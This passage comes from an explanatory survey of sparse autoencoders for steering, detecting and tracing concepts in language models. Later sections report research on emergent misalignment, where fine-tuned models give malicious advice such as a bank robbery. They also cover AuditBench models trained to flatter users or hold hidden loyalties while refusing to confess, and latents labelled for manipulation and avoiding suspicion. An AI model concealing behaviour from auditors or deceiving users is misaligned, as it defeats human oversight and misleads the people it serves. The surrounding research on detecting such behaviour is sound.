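Few latents had both a high input score and a high output score. High input scores were common in the first half of the network, and high output scores were common in the last third. For example, a latent in layer 8 that fires on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of only 0.000005. When the researchers strengthened it too far, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if "primary" had been the previous word. A latent in layer 22 had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. When they strengthened it by a suitable amount, the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

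On AxBench, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 gave scores of 0.546 in layer 20 and 0.470 in layer 31. Both are higher than the scores for the difference of means. The layer 31 score is also higher than ReFT-r1's, while the layer 20 score is 87 per cent of ReFT-r1's. Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but not all of it came from the filter. Without the filter, their latents already scored 0.293 and 0.387, against 0.191 and 0.140 in the original benchmark. In layer 31, this difference accounts for about three quarters of the total gain, so something else in the set-up must have mattered more there than the choice of latents.

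The filter also leaves a user with fewer concepts to steer, because a concept whose only latent is removed can no longer be steered with the autoencoder. In a sample of latents from every layer, even a much lower threshold of 0.01 removed about 60 per cent. If the filtered average on AxBench leaves out the concepts that lost their latents, it is not directly comparable with the other methods' scores, which cover the whole list.

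### Choosing latents with labelled data

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic labels with ones from people. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as cooking, law and sports, where users tag each question with its topics. For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it fired, and predicted the tag whenever that share passed a threshold. They scored each pairing of a latent with a tag by a modified F1:

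F1 = 2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN)

TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. The weight w makes tags of different frequencies comparable. It also penalises false positives heavily. For a tag on 1 per cent of posts, a false positive counts about ten times as much as a false negative. Jørgensen and Hansen kept tags that occurred at least 50 times, removed latents with very low output scores and took the 50 best pairs from each forum.

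They also tuned the strength separately for each latent, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all latents. They tried 20 values on 20 instructions and used cross-validation, so the final score came from answers not used to choose the strength. A single strength is bound to be too weak for some directions and too strong for others, and either error lowers the harmonic mean.

With these changes, latents from several forums scored about as well as the LoRA result from AxBench, in two layers of Gemma-2-9B, but still did not match prompting. The original AxBench scores therefore understated what latents can do, but the comparison with LoRA is uncertain because the two methods were tested on different concepts. LoRA was scored on AxBench's own list, whereas the latents steered towards simple tags, such as "baseball", that the procedure had selected because a latent fitted them. Prompting scored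 higher on these tags than on AxBench's list, so LoRA might have too. The procedure also failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with that model's public autoencoders.

Some of the remaining errors came from the language model that rated the answers. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered towards ornithology, the steered model wrote a biography in which Walt Disney began life as a "mousey-looking bird", but the rater gave it a concept-inclusion score of zero. They describe steering as controlled damage to the model, which fits that answer, and do not recommend it over prompting in products.

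Steering with many latents may work better than steering with one. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Morise (2026) asked models to write a question about a topic and steered them towards one of seven kinds, such as questions about causes or alternatives. The method compares how often each latent fires on labelled examples of the different kinds and computes weights for up to 100 latents. On Gemma-2-9B, it produced the intended kind of question more often than a prompt did for five of the seven kinds.

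This is one of the few results in which latents beat a prompt, but the comparison favours them. For each kind of question, Morise reports the best of 34 combinations of strength and another setting, counting only those that kept the answers well formed. The only other steering method in the comparison also used latents, so the experiment does not show whether a plain difference of means would have done as well with the same examples.

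### Steering a model into another language

*CLaS-Bench* (2026) does include that comparison. The benchmark has 70 questions in 32 languages, and the task is to make a model answer in a chosen language, whatever the language of the question. The score is the harmonic mean of how often the answer is in the right language and how relevant it is, both as percentages. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The prompt is an English sentence added to the question, such as "Respond in German".

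| Target language | Difference of means | Difference of means in the latents | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 97.6 | 85.4 | 60.4 |
| Russian | 97.0 | 67.6 | 57.4 |
| Vietnamese | 96.9 | 11.3 | 79.9 |
| Japanese | 84.6 | 10.0 | 48.0 |
| Swahili | 49.8 | 6.2 | 83.8 |
| Average of 32 languages | 84.5 | 42.3 | 67.7 |

Editing a set of ordinary neurons chosen for each language scored 80.1. Prompting scored lower than the difference of means here, unlike in AxBench, perhaps because the prompt was so short. Its lowest score was 7.1, when the target was English.

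The autoencoder method averages the strengths of all the latents for each language, subtracts one average from the other and decodes the result. It involves no labels for latents, and nobody has to pick any out. A short calculation shows how little separates it from the plain method. Let h̄ₜ and h̄ₛ be the average activations in the target and source languages, and use the same notation for the strengths z and the errors e. Since the decoder is linear:

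h̄ₜ − h̄ₛ = D(z̄ₜ − z̄ₛ) + (ēₜ − ēₛ)

The plain method steers along the left-hand side, and the autoencoder method steers along the first term on the right. In the same layer, the two directions differ only by ēₜ − ēₛ, the difference in average error between the languages. A perfect autoencoder would give the same direction as the plain method, so it could not outperform that method.

The gap of 42 points must therefore come from that error, from the layer or from the strength of the edit. The error could plausibly differ by language, and the paper suggests that the autoencoders' training text may have covered some languages poorly. But public autoencoders existed for only five of the model's layers, while the plain method could use any layer. The best layer was 25 for the latents and 20 for the plain method. The methods also measure strength differently, since the latent method sets the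 length of the edit before decoding and the plain method sets it in the activation itself. *CLaS-Bench* reports that the latents did best at 15, the highest strength tried, so a stronger edit might have done better, though Lamsiyah and colleagues list the selected value as 5. They conclude that the result favours the plain method as a whole but cannot isolate the dictionary as the cause. The result also comes from a single model, because the other model in the benchmark had no public autoencoders.

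*CLaS-Bench* also shows that a good detector can be a poor direction for steering. Linear probes identified the language with over 99 per cent accuracy from layer 14 onwards, yet steering along their directions scored only 48.6. In the earlier example with "cat" at (1, 0) and "happy" at (1, 1), the probe for "cat" was (1, −1), which is twice "cat" minus "happy". Adding it to an activation would therefore make the text more about cats but less happy.

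### Dictionary, labels or selection

The harmful-intent test shows the clearest failure of the dictionary itself. The probe on the reconstruction did not depend on how anyone labelled or chose latents, yet it still lost accuracy on unfamiliar prompts. Fine-tuning on chats helped, so the training data was partly at fault. A 2024 post on a much narrower task, *SAEs discover meaningful features in the IOI task*, suggests the same. Researchers trained autoencoders on sentences from the task they wanted to control, predicting which of two people receives something. The resulting latents came close to features built with knowledge of how the model does the task. However, an autoencoder trained for one task loses much of the appeal of a general dictionary.

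Labels and selection are harder to separate, because a better procedure usually changes both. Jørgensen and Hansen compared random latents with latents chosen by their own procedure, keeping the original automatic labels from Neuronpedia for both groups. The selected latents steered better, even when the selection did not use the output score. This difference must be due to selection, since the labels came from the same source. Their full method also replaced the labels, and its rating for including the concept came close to that of prompting, while random latents with automatic labels remained clearly behind. A latent can have exactly the effect its direction implies and still score zero if its label names something else, so wrong or vague labels probably account for part of the poor AxBench result.

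Bad labels cannot explain why the latents brought no gain in detection, because Kantamneni and colleagues ignored the latents' labels and used labelled data to choose up to 128 latents for each task. A better choice of latents might have helped a little, but Smith and colleagues tried two selection methods on harmful intent and got similar results from both. The most likely cause is therefore the dictionary, along with the fact that linear probes work very well when labelled examples are available.

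### Whether interpretable latents steer better

A high label score does not guarantee good steering. Shuffling an autoencoder's decoder directions among its latents leaves the label score unchanged, but would make each latent steer towards another latent's concept. Any link between label score and steering has to come from training, which fits each latent's encoder and decoder together.

Interpretability and success at steering do seem to be linked, but loosely. Jørgensen and Hansen cite a 2025 study by Xu Wang and colleagues that found some correlation between the two, strongest in JumpReLU autoencoders with few active latents. Jørgensen and Hansen's own experiments cast doubt on the role of sparsity, since autoencoders with many active latents steered about as well. The 2024 post on the narrower task had instead found that sparsity was a better guide to the quality of edits than how well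 the reconstruction preserved the model's predictions.

Jørgensen and Hansen also found, more surprisingly, that steering performance fell only modestly when they dropped the output score and chose latents solely by how well their firing matched a topic. By contrast, Arad and colleagues had found that latents which describe the input well rarely affect the output in the expected way. Their measures may explain part of the disagreement. The output score measures an immediate rise in the probability of one of 20 particular tokens, but a latent for baseball could turn a whole answer towards the sport without making any of those tokens likely straight after a neutral phrase. The input score counts matching tokens, so it would miss a latent that fires reliably on a topic expressed in many different words.

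## Finding unknown concepts and tracing computation

In the comparisons of detection and steering, researchers chose a known concept, such as harmful intent or baseball, and then tested which method handled it best. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders may be weak at acting on known concepts but are powerful for discovering unknown ones.

### Concepts as inputs and concepts as outputs

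In a discovery task, a researcher starts with a question, such as what makes people click on a headline, and wants a list of concepts that might answer it. These concepts are "unknown" only in the sense that the researcher could not have named the right one beforehand. For example, an editor knows what surprise is but may not know that it predicts clicks.

Peng and colleagues use this distinction to explain the poor results. Probes and prompts work well for concepts someone has already named, but they don't provide a list of candidate concepts, as a trained dictionary does.

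They also argue that faulty latents can still be useful for discovery. Suppose a latent labelled "expresses surprise" fires on only half of the headlines that express surprise. Its label can still suggest to a researcher that such headlines get more clicks. The researcher can test this without the latent by having a language model mark every headline that expresses surprise and then comparing clicks. If the label is wrong, the hypothesis will probably fail this test.

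This argument applies to false leads but not to omissions. If the dictionary has no latent for the concept that matters, no later check will reveal the omission. That may be acceptable in a study of headlines, where any new finding is useful, but it is more serious in a safety audit, which aims to avoid missing anything.

### Hypotheses from labelled text

The clearest success comes from some of the same researchers. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, start with a collection of texts that each have an outcome, such as a click rate, and proceed as follows:

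1. An embedding model turns each text into one vector, and the researchers train a small TopK autoencoder, with about a thousand latents, on these vectors.
2. They fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the latents' strengths. An L1 penalty on the coefficients sets most of them to zero, and the researchers adjust it until exactly 20 latents remain.
3. GPT-4o writes three candidate labels for each of these latents after reading ten texts on which it fires strongly and ten on which it fires weakly. The researchers keep the label that best separates strong from weak activations in 200 other texts.

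Each label is then a hypothesis, for example that headlines mentioning surprise get more clicks. A theorem in the paper connects the hypothesis to the latent. Let S(latent) be the difference in average outcome between texts on which the latent fires and the rest, and let S(label) be the same difference for texts that fit the label. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, then

S(label) ≥ S(latent) − δ

where δ is 1 minus the lower of the label's precision and recall, divided by the share of texts that do not fit the label or the share on which the latent is silent, whichever is smaller. Suppose a latent fires on 2 per cent of texts, its label also fits 2 per cent, and S(latent) is 0.15. With precision and recall of 95 per cent, δ is about 0.05 and the label is sure to keep a difference of about 0.10. With precision and recall of 80 per cent, δ is about 0.20 and the theorem guarantees nothing. Imperfect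 labels therefore need a direct test.

Movva and colleagues ran a test on held-out texts. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, marked which texts fitted each label, and a regression then used all 20 labels together to predict the outcome. They counted a hypothesis as significant if its coefficient had a p-value below 0.0025, which is 0.05 divided by 20. A hypothesis that repeats another is unlikely to meet this threshold, so varied hypotheses tend to produce a higher count of significant ones.

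They compared the results with three methods that use no sparse dictionary. BERTopic sorts the embeddings into topics. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and uses a language model to label the network's units. HypoGeniC prompts a language model with labelled examples to generate hypotheses. The table gives the number of significant hypotheses out of 20 and, in brackets, the accuracy of all 20 together (AUC for headlines and speeches, R² for reviews).

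| Method | Headlines | Restaurant reviews | Speeches in Congress | Cost for the speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 15 (0.69) | 15 (0.76) | 15 (0.70) | $1.29, 18 minutes |
| NLParam | 5 (0.66) | 11 (0.58) | 8 (0.65) | $69.92, 15 hours |
| BERTopic | 1 (0.62) | 12 (0.65) | 10 (0.64) | $0.19, 3 minutes |
| HypoGeniC | 3 (0.65) | 12 (0.78) | 5 (0.68) | $11.02, 10 hours |

The autoencoder's advantage is much larger in the number of hypotheses than in accuracy. On the speeches, it produced three times as many significant hypotheses as HypoGeniC, but its AUC was only 0.02 higher. HypoGeniC predicted restaurant ratings slightly better, although its most predictive hypotheses nearly restate the rating. One, for example, is that the reviewer expresses disappointment with the meal.

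NLParam and HypoGeniC need more computation as the number of training texts grows, so the researchers limited both to 20,000 texts, while the autoencoder used 114,000 speeches. That limit cannot explain the result for headlines, because all the methods could use the full training set there. Peng and colleagues add that the hypotheses were also worse when the researchers skipped the autoencoder and selected entries of the embedding directly. This is good evidence that the dictionary itself improves the hypotheses.

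Some of the hypotheses were new. An earlier study of the speeches had listed 300 phrases typical of one party or the other, and counts of those phrases predicted the speaker's party with an AUC of 0.61. Movva and colleagues generated 100 hypotheses, and adding the 33 significant ones to the phrase counts raised the AUC to 0.74. Of the 33, 28 stayed significant when the regression included the phrases. The hypotheses were also easier to interpret than the phrases. For example, the earlier list contains "oil companies", while the matching hypothesis is that the speaker criticises oil companies.

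These hypotheses are still correlations. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) partly addresses this by including other variables in the second step. A researcher could then, for instance, compare the parties' speeches from the same year.

The same approach can compare language models by what they write. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists traits that distinguish one model's answers from another's. Grok-4 asked users for more context more often than GPT-5 did, by 45.6 points, and GPT-OSS-120B used tables more than a Qwen model did. These applications only require the latents to describe text, so their success is not evidence that the embedding model itself computes with the same concepts.

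### Persona latents

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used latents to study what changes inside a model when it becomes emergently misaligned. Emergent misalignment is a side effect of fine-tuning in which a model trained on narrowly bad examples, such as insecure code, starts to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. For example, after fine-tuning on incorrect car maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery when asked for quick ways to make money.

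Wang and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on a middle layer of GPT-4o. They ran the model on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 latents whose average activation had increased most. Then they steered the original model with each one. For the most effective latents, they adjusted the steering strength so that no more than 10 per cent of answers became incoherent, and kept ten. Steering towards these ten latents made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from them made the fine-tuned models less misaligned.

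The most effective latent, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona", fires most strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. It also fires on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Several other latents respond to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns many such characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens them because they make bad advice more likely. This also brings out the characters' other bad behaviour.

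The toxic persona latent might also serve as an early warning. Its strength rose when only 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data was bad, whereas the misalignment score stayed at zero until the bad share reached 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code. The latent's increase also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers had chosen the latent partly for its increase in nine of those misaligned models. A stricter test would apply the latent to models with new kinds of fine-tuning, some harmful and some not.

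Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case for discovery, because they already knew about the misbehaviour, had prompts that brought it out and could grade it automatically. When they ranked latents by their increase on the fine-tuning data alone, the toxic persona and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. Someone who didn't know what to look for would still have to work out which of the 100 mattered.

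The paper compares autoencoders with simpler methods only in a remark that the team made faster progress with autoencoders. One alternative is to subtract the average activation before fine-tuning from the average afterwards, which gives a single direction and needs no dictionary. That direction might steer the model just as well, but it would combine everything that fine-tuning had changed, whereas the separate latents had distinct effects. Steering with the toxic persona latent increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm latents did produce factual errors.

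The main result holds beyond GPT-4o. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared four open models before and after fine-tuning. They found that latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation were more active after fine-tuning. Steering with single latents raised the misalignment rate of aligned models to up to 62 per cent and returned misaligned models almost to normal. The team also searched a million web documents for text related to these latents and found stories about villains and domination. A relevant theme was not enough to make a text cause emergent misalignment, because the structure of the responses, or phrasing typical of a language model, was also important.

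### Audits for hidden behaviour

A harder test of discovery is to look for misbehaviour without knowing what it is. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or holding a secret geopolitical loyalty. They then trained the models not to confess. The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with each model and use one additional tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. They ran each combination of model and tool 16 times.

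The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with chat alone and 58.0 per cent with the best tool. That tool had a helper model write many different openings for a text and let the audited model continue them outside the chat format. Two similar tools reached 53.2 and 51.6 per cent. All three needed only the audited model's outputs. Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit on any type of model.

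The autoencoder tool ran the audited model on 50 generic prompts and listed the 50 most active latents at each token, leaving out tokens whose latents had no common theme. This design may have missed a lot, since a latent for a geopolitical loyalty may not fire if none of the prompts involves politics. The tool also ranked latents by how active they were, while Wang and colleagues ranked them by how much fine-tuning had changed them. Some of the failures may be due to the investigator, since Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools could reveal useful evidence without improving the investigator's guesses. The investigator sometimes used a tool too little, could not separate useful evidence from noise, or failed to form a hypothesis from the evidence.

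These problems do not fully explain the autoencoder's weak results, because activation oracles faced most of them too. Activation oracles are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. They also worked from 50 generic prompts, and the same investigator used their output, yet they beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The comparison is not exact, since the oracles read a different layer, but it suggests that activations on generic prompts did contain useful evidence.

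Developers have nonetheless begun to use latents in their own assessments. In the system card released with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic says it experimented with sparse autoencoder features, activation oracles and attribution graphs as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of Anthropic's methods for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes an autoencoder trained on activations from about two thirds of the way through the network. Anthropic used gradients to estimate which latents most affected the output. These latents had labels including "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion".

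A latent with such a label is a reason to investigate, but the label may be wrong or too broad. Using the latent in an assessment also does not show how much it added beyond reading the model's outputs. *AuditBench* gives better evidence of this because it measures success with and without each tool.

### Does the distinction explain the mixed record?

The results only partly fit the distinction between known and unknown concepts. Sparse autoencoders did well at generating hypotheses and seem to have helped with emergent misalignment, but they hardly helped in *AuditBench*, where the concept was also unknown. So a sparse autoencoder is not always the right tool for finding an unknown concept.

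The two kinds of task also overlap. Kantamneni and colleagues selected the latents that differed most between two classes of text and trained a classifier on them. Movva and colleagues selected the latents that best predicted an outcome and labelled them. The selection steps are nearly the same, but the first study measured accuracy, while the second mainly counted distinct findings that a person could read. An autoencoder can therefore be less accurate than another method but produce more of these findings from the same data.

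Valuing a readable list is reasonable if autoencoders are compared with other methods that produce one. Using the distinction between known and unknown concepts to excuse autoencoders from that comparison would shield them from criticism, but Peng and colleagues include three competing methods in their main example. They also accept that results on known concepts are improving, and that some researchers consider tasks involving known concepts the most important.

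Having a way to rank the latents seems to matter more. Movva and colleagues could rank them by an outcome, and Wang and colleagues by the change from one model to another. The tool in *AuditBench* could do neither. If this explanation is right, the same tool should do better when it ranks latents by how much they changed during fine-tuning. An auditor can only do this with access to an earlier version of the model, and a behaviour learned during the main training run might not show up as a change.

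### From latents to circuits

Researchers use latents not only to describe what an activation contains, but also to explain how a model gets from its input to its output. The explanation is a circuit, which is a network of latents in different layers with links showing which ones affect which.

Sparse feature circuits build this network from ordinary autoencoders. The researcher picks a number to explain, such as the gap between the model's scores for "is" and "are". There are far too many latents to remove one at a time, so a gradient g estimates how much the number changes with each entry of the activation. Since the activation is b + Σ zᵢdᵢ + e, where e is the reconstruction error, the estimated contributions are:

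latent i: zᵢ(g·dᵢ)
error: g·e

The researcher keeps the latents with the largest contributions and repeats the calculation for the links between layers. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that these estimates only select candidates. The researcher must still confirm by intervention that changing one latent changes the next as the circuit predicts.

The circuit needs a separate node for the error, usually called an error node. In the earlier editing example, the activation was (2, 0, 0.5), the first latent accounted for (2, 0, 0) and the error was (0, 0, 0.5). Suppose the number to explain is the first entry plus twice the third. The latent contributes 2 and the error contributes 1, so the error is responsible for a third of the result even though it makes up only 6 per cent of the activation's squared length. A circuit without an error node would omit this contribution. agarriga explains in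 *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* that an unimportant error node means the latents describe the circuit well, while an important one means the dictionary has missed something relevant.

An ordinary autoencoder has another limitation here, since it describes the activation at one point but not the step that produced it. A transcoder imitates that step. It reads the input x of a component, such as the part of a layer that processes each token separately, and learns to predict the component's output y through a sparse set of latents:

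z = ReLU(Wx + c), y ≈ b + Dz

Representing activations as linear combinations of latents makes links between layers easy to calculate. Components add their outputs to a running total that later components read. If latent i in one layer has decoder direction dᵢ, and latent j in a later layer has encoder direction wⱼ, then the direct contribution of i to j, before the ReLU, is zᵢ(wⱼ·dᵢ), where zᵢ is the strength of latent i. The dot product is the same for every text, and only zᵢ varies. Attention and the rescaling of activations between layers complicate this, so researchers usually hold both fixed at their values for a particular prompt.

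The result is an attribution graph, which runs from the tokens of the prompt through the active latents and error nodes to the model's next token. Researchers remove the weak links until the graph is small enough to read. Because researchers hold some of the model's computation fixed, each graph explains one response to one prompt.

Peng and colleagues describe an example that Jack Lindsey and colleagues published in 2025. A language model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and whose second ended in "rabbit". It could have planned the rhyme in advance or found it only at the end of the second line. Immediately after the first line, two latents were active, one for words that rhyme with "it" and one for "rabbit". This suggests that the model planned the rhyme before it started the second line, and interventions supported that interpretation. The inference depends on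 the second latent being specific to "rabbit", because activity in a latent for animals in general would have been weak evidence of a planned rhyme.

In another example, the model added 36 and 59. One latent represented a sum ending in 5, another represented adding roughly 40 and 50, and together they led to the answer 95. A probe could have tested for either, but only after someone thought to look for it.

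Two successful examples do not show how often tracing works. Even a graph that predicts the model's output may describe a different computation from the one the model performs. For example, if a component of the model adds two digits, a transcoder could instead learn a table of all 100 pairs, which gives the same answers. Sparsity may encourage this, since a table needs only one active latent for each sum. Results can also depend heavily on the prompt. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a 2026 study of sentiment circuits in Gemma-2-2B, in which the gain in F1 was 37 points with one prompt template and 3 points with another.

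Tracing may not always require a dictionary. Aryaman Arora and colleagues argued in 2026 that circuits in language models are already sparse when described in terms of ordinary neurons. If so, researchers could trace them without training transcoders or dealing with error nodes. Feucht and colleagues relied largely on copying activations between prompts to work out how Llama adds months, but they needed a specific idea of what to look for. The line-break study by Gurnee and colleagues combined the two approaches, using latents to find the mechanism and the curve to explain it.

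### Why a successful edit can mislead

Researchers usually test a circuit with interventions, but these can mislead, as in the earlier example of an activation with three entries. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) explains when this happens.

Researchers often test a direction v by activation patching, in which they copy the component along v from one prompt's activation to another's. Suppose v = (u + w)/√2, where u and w are perpendicular directions of length one. The two prompts differ along u, but u has no effect on the output. The output depends on w, but the prompts do not differ along w, so this route is dormant. If Δ is the difference between the two activations, patching changes the second activation by:

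(v·Δ)v = ½(u·Δ)(u + w)

The edit therefore moves the activation along w by half of the difference between the prompts along u, which changes the output. Copying the whole activation would not move it along w, because the prompts have the same value in that direction.

This also happens in real language models. Makelov and colleagues studied the task of predicting which of two people receives something, and measured how far a patch reduced the gap between the model's scores for the two names. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), patching one direction in a single component reduced the gap by 46.7 per cent, but copying the component's entire output widened it by 8 per cent. So the component did not normally carry the information that the patch seemed to reveal.

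If patching a direction has a larger effect than patching the whole activation, that is a warning sign of the illusion but not proof, since this also happened with a direction that Makelov and colleagues considered valid. They propose more specific checks. One is to remove u from the direction and patch along w alone. If the effect disappears, the original patch depended on the dormant route, and if it stays about the same, that is evidence against the illusion. Another is to measure how much ordinary activations vary along each direction, because they vary very little along a dormant one.

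Checking that the edit is small does not help. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that the component of Δ along one direction can never be longer than Δ itself, so the edit is always within the natural range of sizes. Wu and colleagues replied to Makelov in 2024 that such effects can still be meaningful. They may be for someone who only wants to control a model, since a dormant route that reliably changes the output is still useful. But the objection applies to claims about how the model works without the edit.

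Removing a latent can also make it look unused when the model does use it. If two routes carry the same information, removing one may leave the output unchanged. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore warn against drawing general conclusions from a removal about whether a latent is necessary.

The same reasoning applies to the persona latents. Wang and colleagues made the original GPT-4o misaligned by steering, which showed that the direction can cause misalignment, but steering might have worked through a mechanism that fine-tuning does not use. Suppressing the latents in the fine-tuned models is better evidence, because fine-tuning had already strengthened them. Returning each latent to its strength before fine-tuning, and no lower, would be better still, since a stronger push in the negative direction could also suppress bad behaviour through a mechanism the model does not normally use.
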